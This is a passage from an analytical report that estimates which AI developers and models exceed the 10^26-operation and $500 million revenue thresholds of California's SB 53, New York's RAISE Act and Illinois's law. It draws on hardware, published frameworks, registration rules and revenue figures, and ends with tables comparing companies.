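In the table, "very likely" means a probability above about 90% and "likely" means about 65% to 90%. "Undetermined" means the evidence does not strongly support either answer. The grades are judgments based on evidence about hardware, size and earlier models.

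| Model or family | Above 10^26? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Very likely | OpenAI's largest run, on more than 100,000 GPUs; only a very short and inefficient run would fall short |
| Claude Mythos | Very likely | Twice the price of Opus 4.6, ample capacity, and informal estimates 5 to 13 times the threshold |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Likely | OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, but may have reused an older base |
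| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Likely | Much more capacity than for Opus 4, and possibly the same base as Mythos |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.5 | Likely | Opus 4 was already near the threshold, and Anthropic's capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.7 | Likely | Above the threshold if built on Grok 4's base; a small new base is possible |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon | Likely | Flagship models from a laboratory that needed only about 2% of its chips for 90 days |
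| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undetermined | Google had the capacity, but rival models of early 2025 fell on both sides of the threshold |
| Gemini Flash models | Undetermined | Google keeps them small, so its total capacity says little about them |
| Muse Spark | Undetermined | First model from a new laboratory, released soon after its largest site grew |

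## What developers have declared under the laws

A developer has records of its own training compute, so it doesn't have to estimate the figure from chip counts or test scores. No agency classifies a model before its release, so each company makes the first decision about whether it has trained a frontier model and must publish the documents that the laws require. Those documents show whether the company believes it has exceeded 10^26 operations, but they don't necessarily identify the model that did.

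### What the laws make developers publish

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their frontier models. Both states also require every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

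The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a transparency report to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same contents for California's reports. Neither list includes training compute, which determines whether the laws apply to a developer, so a developer can comply with both laws without publishing that figure.

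The required reports also don't have to state that the model exceeds the threshold. A developer can put the required facts in a system card or model card, which many companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and limits. Anthropic and others issued such cards before any of the three laws existed, so a system card is evidence that a model is above 10^26 operations only if the developer identifies it as a report under one of the laws.

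New York requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another is the thresholds the developer uses to recognize a dangerous model, but these concern what the model can do, not how many operations its training took. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, but the act does not require the developer to name them.

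Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This doesn't help outsiders learn about compute, because a company that never includes its compute figure hasn't redacted it and doesn't have to explain why it is missing.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 all came out before the law took effect, so none required a report. Developers therefore never had to declare most of the models with the best outside estimates of training compute.

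A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, even if the model is far above the threshold. New York will instead require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

### OpenAI's framework

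OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company writes that, under SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so OpenAI is in effect acknowledging that it is one.

Two other passages support this reading. OpenAI defines the document's scope as "frontier models as defined under the TFAIA" (the initials of SB 53's formal name) and makes its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the law for its covered models in the United States. It also contrasts the document with its older Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI thus presents the number of operations as helping to determine the new framework's scope.

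The company doesn't name the models concerned or give a compute figure. Its risk tiers are based on a model's abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help, and don't depend on how much compute was used to train it.

The framework also covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, which presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. If GPT-5 took about half the state threshold, as the rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures suggests, it would fall within the framework's scope only because of the European rule. OpenAI documents its risk assessments under both laws in a Safety and Security Model Report, and notes that SB 53 calls this a transparency report. Such a report therefore does not show which of the two thresholds a model has passed.

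The date of OpenAI's framework does not show when the company crossed 10^26 operations, which it probably did with GPT-4.5 in 2024. OpenAI has committed to reassessing the framework at least once a year and publishing material changes within 30 days, so later editions may be more specific, but neither state requires them to be.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic made its declaration on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The article describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out its plans under the law.

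Anthropic's document is called the Frontier Compliance Framework. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic refers to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and explains that the law requires frontier AI developers to publish a framework. That phrase alone is weaker evidence than OpenAI's reference to the statutory definition, because people in the industry use "frontier" loosely for any leading laboratory. The framework's stated purpose is stronger evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains its voluntary safety policy, while the new framework will serve as "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". A company below the threshold would have little reason to write a second document for a law that did not apply to it.

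| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Published | 28 May 2026 | 19 December 2025 |
| Stated role under SB 53 | The company's frontier AI framework | The company's compliance framework |
| Stated scope | Frontier models as SB 53 defines them, and EU models with systemic risk | "Our frontier models" |
| Models named as frontier models | None | None in the announcement |
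| Compute figure | None | None in the announcement |
| Separate voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic's date is more informative than OpenAI's because the outside evidence is evenly balanced on whether Anthropic's 2025 models exceeded the threshold. By December 2025 it had released Claude Opus 4, whose estimated range is centered on the threshold, and Claude Opus 4.5, which is somewhat more likely to be above it. It may also have started training Mythos, which it presented in April 2026. An unfinished training run can be enough to bring a developer under the law, so any of the three models could have led Anthropic to conclude that it was covered.

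Anthropic's declaration is only weak evidence that any one model exceeds the threshold. For example, assume there was a 50% chance that Opus 4 exceeds it and an independent 80% chance that Anthropic had become a frontier developer by some other route, through Opus 4.5 or a training run in progress. The chance of at least one was then 90%, so learning that Anthropic is covered would raise the probability for Opus 4 from 50% to 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

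Opus 4.5 may have reused Opus 4's base, so whether one is above the threshold may not be independent of whether the other is. If it did reuse the base, Opus 4.5 is above the threshold whenever Opus 4 is. The chance that at least one of them is above it is then 80%, and if at least one is, the probability for Opus 4 rises to 63% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Even a completely reliable statement about the company would not establish whether Opus 4 is above the threshold.

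### Voluntary frameworks and a law firm's list

Many companies had safety frameworks before any law required them to publish one. Anthropic noted when it endorsed SB 53 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had policies similar to its own. New York's legislature likewise said in its findings for the amended act that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

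Any framework from Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon or Nvidia that predates SB 53 is evidence of the company's safety policy, not of its training compute. A document from one of these companies counts as a declaration if the company says SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires it to publish the document, or if it applies the statutory definition of a frontier model to its own models. A general promise to follow applicable law doesn't count, because a company on either side of the threshold could make it.

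The law firm Alston & Bird lists OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot) and Meta (Llama) as subject to the RAISE Act. The test it describes includes a training cost above $100 million, a requirement New York dropped in March 2026. The firm gives no compute figure for any of the five companies in the relevant passage.

The list doesn't match the compute evidence well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold, and its unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth probably was too. Microsoft's Copilot is a product, and a company that only builds products on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. The list also omits xAI, despite strong evidence that Grok-3 exceeded the threshold. It seems to be a list of the best-known AI companies, so the inclusion of Meta and Microsoft is weak evidence that either is a frontier developer.

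### How much a framework changes the odds

A framework is strong evidence of coverage only if companies below the threshold seldom publish one. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of being a large frontier developer, based on other evidence. The table shows how that chance changes depending on whether the company has published an SB 53 framework. The publication rates are invented for illustration.

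| Uncovered companies that publish anyway | Chance of coverage if the company publishes (95% of covered companies do) | If it does not | Chance of coverage if the company publishes (70% of covered companies do) | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 93% | 24% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% | 54% | 43% |

A published framework is almost conclusive evidence that a company is covered if nearly all covered companies publish one and hardly any others do (top left of the table), but it is almost no evidence if many uncovered companies publish one and many covered companies don't (bottom right).

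Companies below the threshold have reasons to publish a framework. Business customers may ask for one, and a company that already has a voluntary policy can adapt it with little work. A developer just below the threshold may be unsure whether a regulator would count the computation used to generate its synthetic training text. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that they had, and a developer could do the same with a compute threshold.

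A developer that publicly says it is covered takes on legal risk, because it will find it harder to argue later that the law does not apply to it. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company's lawyers would probably prefer a voluntary policy that doesn't mention the statute. A framework that cites SB 53 as a binding obligation therefore probably belongs near the top of the table, well above one that doesn't cite the law.

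A missing framework is harder to interpret than a published one. The company may have trained no model above 10^26 operations, or its revenue may be too low for the framework duty to apply. It may also be late in publishing one, or count its operations in a way that keeps the total under the threshold.

The penalties are too small to rule out the last two explanations. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for a large frontier developer, so bad publicity may be the stronger incentive to comply.

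### New York's register of developers

New York will require a more formal declaration from 1 January 2027. From that date, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

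WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that New York would begin registering AI developers in November. The state opened its portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Companies have until 1 January to register.

Under the New York State Senate's text, the statement must identify:

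- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its main office and any offices in New York;
- for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did so in the previous five years;
- for a company with a publicly traded parent, anyone who owns 50% or more;
- three contacts for official questions.

The statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or any of the information changes materially.

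The act does not require the statement to include the developer's revenue, the names of its frontier models or their training compute. It lets DIGIT decide the statement's form and ask for further information, so the office could request all three. The ownership details can help show whether the act covers a developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

DIGIT must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, but the act sets no deadline for the first list. The act excludes only contact details from publication, so it seems the office may also publish addresses and owners.

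This official list will name companies, not models, and it will be incomplete. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million in the previous year does not have to file, nor does a large developer whose frontier models have no connection with New York. A company that has only begun a large training run in the state must file if its revenue is high enough, so a name on the list will not prove that the company has a finished model above 10^26 operations.

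A New York filing should still be better evidence than a framework on a company's website. A company that files has to help pay for DIGIT's work, as all large frontier developers do, and can be fined for submitting false information. Few companies would accept that just to improve their reputation. Those that file will also have a reason to notice who hasn't, because another company would reduce their share of the cost. The act calls for "pro rata shares" without specifying the formula, but if the cost were divided equally, adding a sixth company would lower each share from 20% to about 17%.

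A company's absence from the list will be weaker evidence of its status than its presence would be. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue. The provision also applies to a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines, so a company could dispute whether it is covered. The attorney general can seek larger penalties if a large frontier developer fails to transmit a required document, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

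The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae both give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers that must register. These news reports agree with the two companies' own statements about SB 53, whose test is nearly identical, but they are not a ruling by the state. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register.

Incident reports will identify frontier models more directly, but they too are exempt from the public-records law, so the public will not see them. Every frontier developer, including small ones, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The developer must explain why the event qualifies, and it can qualify only if it involves a frontier model, so a developer that files a report implicitly declares that a model is above the threshold. From 2028, DIGIT will publish a yearly report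 on incidents, with the information anonymized and combined.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, summaries of internal-use risk are due 30 days after the end of each quarter under the department's current guidance. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April.

### Who can check a declaration

Each company first decides for itself whether the laws cover it, and lawyers are advising their clients to document that decision. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends assessing whether a company's training exceeds, or is intended to exceed, 10^26 operations. National Law Review suggests a "coverage memorandum" that records how the company classified its models, what it assumed about computing, its affiliates' revenue, its connections with New York and any exemptions. A developer that follows this advice will have a record of the figure that outsiders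 are trying to estimate, but neither state requires it to publish the memorandum.

New York is better placed than California to obtain training compute figures. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which could include these figures. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the California agency that oversees SB 53 has no comparable general power.

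New York is also expanding its capacity to enforce the act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center will start with companies that have submitted frameworks, so it is less likely to find a developer that has wrongly concluded that the law doesn't apply to it. The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have the same limitation.

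California has no equivalent of New York's register, and its official descriptions of who is covered are general. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the intended targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which adds nothing to the numerical test. Coverage was still an open issue in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a report on the law's implementation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies such policies should cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law.

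They describe the law as trusting developers to manage and disclose their risks while giving public bodies the means to verify developers' claims. California has so far had to rely mostly on trust for the compute threshold. A penalty case over a missing framework could change that if the company denied being covered. The attorney general would then have to show that the company had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the best evidence would be the company's own training records.

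## Which developers the laws cover

All three laws impose their duties on companies. One model above 10^26 operations makes its developer a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if the company also has enough revenue, regardless of how much compute its other models used. Doubt about a single model therefore matters only if it leaves the company's status uncertain, which it often doesn't.

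### Several uncertain models, one company

A finished model still counts after a company withdraws it, because the model does not have to be on the market. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier version of the California bill, points out that a company could qualify without deploying any model.

An unfinished training run also counts while the developer intends to take it past the threshold. If the developer abandons the run at 5 × 10^25 operations, it has not used the required computing power and no longer intends to, so under the California and New York wording it seems to stop being a frontier developer unless it has another qualifying model.

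A company is covered if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, so it can be more likely to be covered than any single model is to exceed the threshold. Suppose a company has trained three models, each with a 40% chance of exceeding 10^26 operations. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the chance that none exceeds it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one does is 78%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, either all three models exceed it or none does, and the chance stays at 40%.

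Real errors lie between these cases. An outsider who overestimates a company's utilization probably does so for all of its models, and models built on the same base share most of their operations. But chip counts and run lengths differ between pre-training runs. The table's middle column assumes that errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier calculation from Epoch AI's confidence labels, and that the errors for any two models have a correlation of 0.5.

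| Chance for each of three models | At least one, independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 65% | 40% |
| 75% | 98% | 93% | 75% |

The calculation includes only publicly known models. Companies also train models for internal use and start training runs that they have not announced, and any of these could put a company over the threshold.

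### Revenue and control

The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status in California in 2026 depends on its revenue in 2025. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, when the relevant year will be 2026. A fast-growing company can therefore be below $500 million for California's law in 2026 and above it when the other two laws take effect. Money from investors is not revenue, so a large funding round does not make a start-up a large frontier developer.

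Affiliates' revenue also counts. California's definition of an affiliate, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", and New York's uses the same words. Neither definition sets a percentage of shares needed for control. A wholly owned laboratory is clearly an affiliate, but the status of a minority investor with special voting rights could be disputed.

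Short summaries of the law sometimes omit that affiliates' revenue counts. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and does not mention affiliates. A reader relying on it could wrongly exclude a lab that has low revenue but a high-revenue parent company.

Although affiliates' revenue is counted together, the definition of a frontier developer concerns the person who trained the model and does not mention affiliates. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have minority stakes in Anthropic, but those investments do not make any of them a frontier developer. Renting out chips for someone else's training run should not be enough either, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the definition as excluding companies that only host other developers' models.

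The laws are less clear about joint projects. The New York State Senate's text defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that trained a model together could count as one developer. The definition covers only nongovernmental bodies, which suggests that the act would not cover a model trained by a government laboratory.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

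The strongest evidence that the laws cover OpenAI is GPT-6 Astra, which would be near the threshold only if its training run was both very short and very inefficient. But OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. For the start of 2026, the best evidence is GPT-4.5, whose hardware suggests about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's declaration under SB 53 removes most of the remaining doubt. Press reports put the company's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, 26 times the $500 million revenue threshold.

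Claude Mythos is the Anthropic model with the strongest evidence of exceeding the compute threshold. Informal estimates put it at 5 to 13 times that level. Anthropic had declared itself subject to SB 53 before it presented Mythos. Its revenue is also well above the $500 million threshold. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by August. Even if sales had stayed at the January level all year, they would have totaled about twice the required amount.

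The laws almost certainly cover Google, although no single Gemini model is almost certain to exceed the threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so only the compute test matters. Gemini 4 Argon is the strongest candidate because Google had the most computing capacity by the time it trained that model. No one has published a compute estimate for it or for the two previous flagships, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. But if each of the three has a 75% chance of exceeding the threshold and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that Google has trained at least one frontier model is 93%. Google also had more computing capacity than any other developer for unannounced runs.

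xAI has the best compute evidence of the four in Grok-3, which came out above 10^26 operations in every hardware case, including a deliberately pessimistic one. Its revenue needs a closer look. Bloomberg reported that xAI's revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, after nearly doubling from the quarter before. The AI business on its own therefore probably earned less than $500 million that year, and without affiliates xAI might have escaped the stricter duties.

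Counting affiliates' revenue changes the result. xAI merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and X's revenue of more than $2 billion a year is enough to pass the revenue test. Musk also controlled SpaceX, whose revenue he expected to reach about $15.5 billion in 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but the two were arguably affiliates before that because Musk controlled both. xAI would pass the test even if a court disagreed.

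### Meta

Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion. The evidence that it meets the compute threshold is weaker than for the other four developers because its best-documented models fall below 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B reached 38% of the threshold, and Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth was about half. If Meta had planned to train Behemoth with more than 10^26 operations, it would have met the definition of a frontier developer during the run, but there is no public evidence of such a plan, and SB 53 was not yet in force.

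Whether Meta is covered therefore depends on Muse Spark and later models, or on a declaration by the company. Its general safety framework is not such a declaration, because Meta first published a framework in February 2025, before the law existed.

Meta's computing capacity is stronger evidence that the company is covered than that Muse Spark exceeded the threshold. Meta's new laboratory may have kept Muse Spark, its first model, small, but a company with so much hardware is less likely to have started no run above the threshold since then. Meta is probably a large frontier developer, but there is a real chance that it is not.

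### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple

These four companies have far more than enough revenue, and a run of 10^26 operations, at about $139 million, would cost each of them less than 0.1% of a year's sales. It is harder to tell whether they have made such a run, because all four can rely on other companies' models.

In August 2025, Microsoft announced MAI-1-preview, its own large language model, and said it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would need 193 days to reach the threshold, so the model was probably below it. Microsoft has since been training more models and could use many more chips for them, but it has not published enough to estimate their training compute.

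Amazon develops the Nova models and has not disclosed their size, data or hardware. Its largest site in Epoch AI's data, at New Carlisle, serves Anthropic, so the capacity of Amazon's data centers is weak evidence of how much computing power its own researchers have used. Amazon has the money and chips to train a frontier model, but there is little other evidence of whether it has trained one.

Nvidia publishes more, and said in December 2025 that Nemotron 3 Ultra would have about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion active for each token. A model of that size needs about 333 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Nvidia sells chips to every leading developer and releases its own models mainly to encourage people to use them, so it has less reason than those developers do to compete on model size.

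Apple's 2024 paper on its foundation models describes a server model trained on 8,192 of Google's TPUv4 chips. At 40% utilization, that cluster would take about three and a half years to reach the threshold. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. That makes Apple like a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model, so under the California and New York wording it would be a frontier developer only if its own share of the training exceeded the threshold.

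### Mistral, Cohere and the new laboratories

Mistral AI and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, both sell widely used models but fall short on both tests. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Those chips would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Mistral would have needed far more hardware for Mistral Large 4 to cross the threshold, which is possible, but there is no direct evidence of it. Cohere's Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

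Press reports put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at about $240 million at the end of 2025 and Mistral's annualized revenue at slightly over $400 million in February 2026. Mistral had grown rapidly, so its total revenue for 2025 must have been lower. Both reported amounts exceed the $100 million threshold in an earlier version of California's bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the legislature raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns. Mistral's chief executive expected revenue above €1 billion in 2026. If that happens, Mistral's status as a large frontier developer will depend only on the compute test when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect.

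Some newer laboratories have plenty of money for training but almost no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised about $3 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost an estimated $139 million, or 7% of the $2 billion Thinking Machines Lab raised. *SB 53 FAQs* cites a lower estimate from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, $70 million at mid-2024 prices, which would be 3.5%.

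Such a laboratory could be a frontier developer today without anyone outside it knowing. Its revenue is too low to require a framework or a New York registration, so the public would have no document showing its status until it released a frontier model.

### Chinese developers

The largest Chinese technology companies easily pass the revenue test. Alibaba reported revenue of 996 billion yuan (about $137 billion) for the year ending March 2025. Tencent's revenue is above $100 billion a year, and Xiaomi's is above $50 billion. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private, but its 2024 revenue was about $155 billion, according to press reports.

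Alibaba said that it trained Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. That training would have passed 10^26 operations only if about 460 billion parameters were active for each token. This is nearly half of a trillion-parameter model, far above the 3% to 5% that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models activate. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, from 2024, has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. A successor would need about 46 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Xiaomi's MiMo models are probably below the threshold too, judging from similar open-weight models.

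ByteDance is the hardest developer to classify. A weakly supported estimate puts its 2024 Doubao model at a quarter of the threshold, and a later model could have crossed it, since ByteDance spends more on computing than most Chinese rivals. But the company publishes little about its closed models, so its status is best left undetermined.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are better documented and probably below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek's models in October 2025. It also noted that US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, its largest model in April 2026, V4-Pro, was still at only a tenth of the threshold.

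Z.ai's revenue is also well below the threshold. Its stock-market documents show 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024 and 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published no comparable accounts, and affiliates' revenue could matter for both. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded and controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund that reportedly manages about $10 billion and returned more than 50% in 2025. A fund of that size that earned 50% and kept a fifth of the gain would collect $1 billion in fees, twice the threshold, regardless of DeepSeek's own revenue. Moonshot's possible affiliate is Alibaba, which disclosed a stake of about 36% in 2024. Whether a stake of that size gives Alibaba control would depend on Moonshot's voting arrangements.

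Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot can be a large frontier developer unless it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Either company's revenue would matter once it began a training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations.

### Where the model has to be

New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would cover a Chinese developer above the threshold only if the developer's models met that condition. According to National Law Review, the location of a company's headquarters does not decide coverage by itself. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, but the statute also covers models trained partly in New York that nobody there can use.

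Making a model available to others counts as deploying it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A chatbot open to New Yorkers or a model that New York businesses can use through an API meets the condition. A service that accepts only users in China does not meet it, unless the company develops or runs the model partly in New York.

Open-weight models are harder to keep out of the state. Anyone in New York can download one and run it on a local server, and the model is then "operating" there even if the developer has no office or customers in the state. Under the registration rule, which is worded differently, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing. A company that published its weights abroad could argue that somebody else was operating the model, but that argument looks weak because letting New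 Yorkers copy the model would probably count as deploying it.

California's law has no such condition, and Morrison Foerster suggests that it may apply outside the state. The omission alone does not prove that it does, because California courts normally presume that a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A foreign developer with no users or operations in California would have a reasonable defense, but that defense would be much weaker if its chatbot had many Californian users.

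None of this changes the result for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta, because all five offer their models to people in both states, but it could for ByteDance. If ByteDance trained a model above the threshold and offered it only in China, New York's act would probably not apply, while whether California's law applied would be open to dispute. A state could also find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States, though ByteDance has large businesses there.

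### Published counts of covered companies

California's legislators described the companies they expected the bill to cover but did not say how many there were. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's author says it applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. The bill's sponsors put the spending at "hundreds of millions or billions". A single training run at the threshold costs less than that, so these descriptions suggest a smaller group than the legal test covers.

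In New York, too, neither the act nor the state's announcement of its registration portal names a covered company or product, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

*SB 53 FAQs* gives the clearest count, with only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, known to have met both of the bill's conditions. The count predates September 2025 and uses the earlier $100 million revenue threshold. It would probably have been the same at $500 million, but only because xAI could add X's revenue to its own.

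The number is so low mainly because of the word "known". The FAQ left out companies whose models might have exceeded the threshold if nobody had shown publicly that they did. This excluded Google, which had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 4. The Assembly committee's September analysis calls Anthropic "a frontier model developer", but it appears to use the phrase in its ordinary sense. Alston & Bird's list of five companies differs because it seems to be based on the best-known products rather than the compute evidence.

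The number of covered developers has also risen. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had declared that it was covered, and Google's capacity had grown enough that a training run above the threshold needed only about 2% of its laboratory's chips. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected the law to cover more developers as more models crossed the threshold.

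A review in California could produce an official assessment of which developers the state's law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider how well a company can tell whether it is covered and how far outsiders can verify the answer. The law does not require a list of companies, but the department would find it hard to judge either point without trying to classify some of them.

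### The companies compared

The table shows each company's status under both tests. "Large" means a large frontier developer. Confidence is the chance that the stated status is right. High means above about 90%, and moderate means about 65% to 90%. Undetermined statuses have no confidence grade because the evidence does not support one. Revenue is for 2025 unless the table gives another period, and the figures for OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance come from press reports or executives' statements, not audited accounts.

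| Company | Compute evidence | Revenue | Status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra very likely above; declared under SB 53 | About $13 billion | Large | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos very likely above; declared under SB 53 | Well above $1 billion | Large | High |
| Google | Three flagship Gemini models likely above | $403 billion (Alphabet) | Large | High |
| xAI | Grok-3 above in every hardware case | Above $2 billion with X | Large | High |
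| Meta | Llama models below; ample capacity for later ones | $201 billion | Probably large | Moderate |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview probably below; later models unknown | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | Undetermined | – |
| Amazon | Nothing published on the Nova models | $717 billion | Undetermined | – |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra would need 333 trillion tokens | $216 billion (year to January 2026) | Probably not covered | Moderate |
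| Apple | 2024 model far below; newer ones based on Gemini | $416 billion (year to September 2025) | Probably not covered | Moderate |
| Mistral | Large 3 trained on only 3,000 chips | Below $500 million | Probably not covered | Moderate |
| Cohere | Command A would need 150 trillion tokens | About $240 million (annualized) | Probably not covered | High |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Nothing published; money for a run above the threshold | Little | Undetermined, but not large | – |
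| ByteDance | Weak estimate of a quarter of the threshold in 2024 | About $155 billion (2024) | Undetermined | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max would need 460 billion active parameters | $137 billion (year to March 2025) | Probably not covered | Moderate |
| Tencent | 2024 model at 2% of the threshold | Above $100 billion | Probably not covered | Moderate |
| Xiaomi | Similar open-weight models far below | Above $50 billion | Probably not covered | Moderate |
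| DeepSeek | V4-Pro at a tenth of the threshold | Undisclosed; hedge fund's fees may count | Probably not covered | High |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 at about a fifth, with assumed data | Undisclosed | Probably not covered | Moderate |
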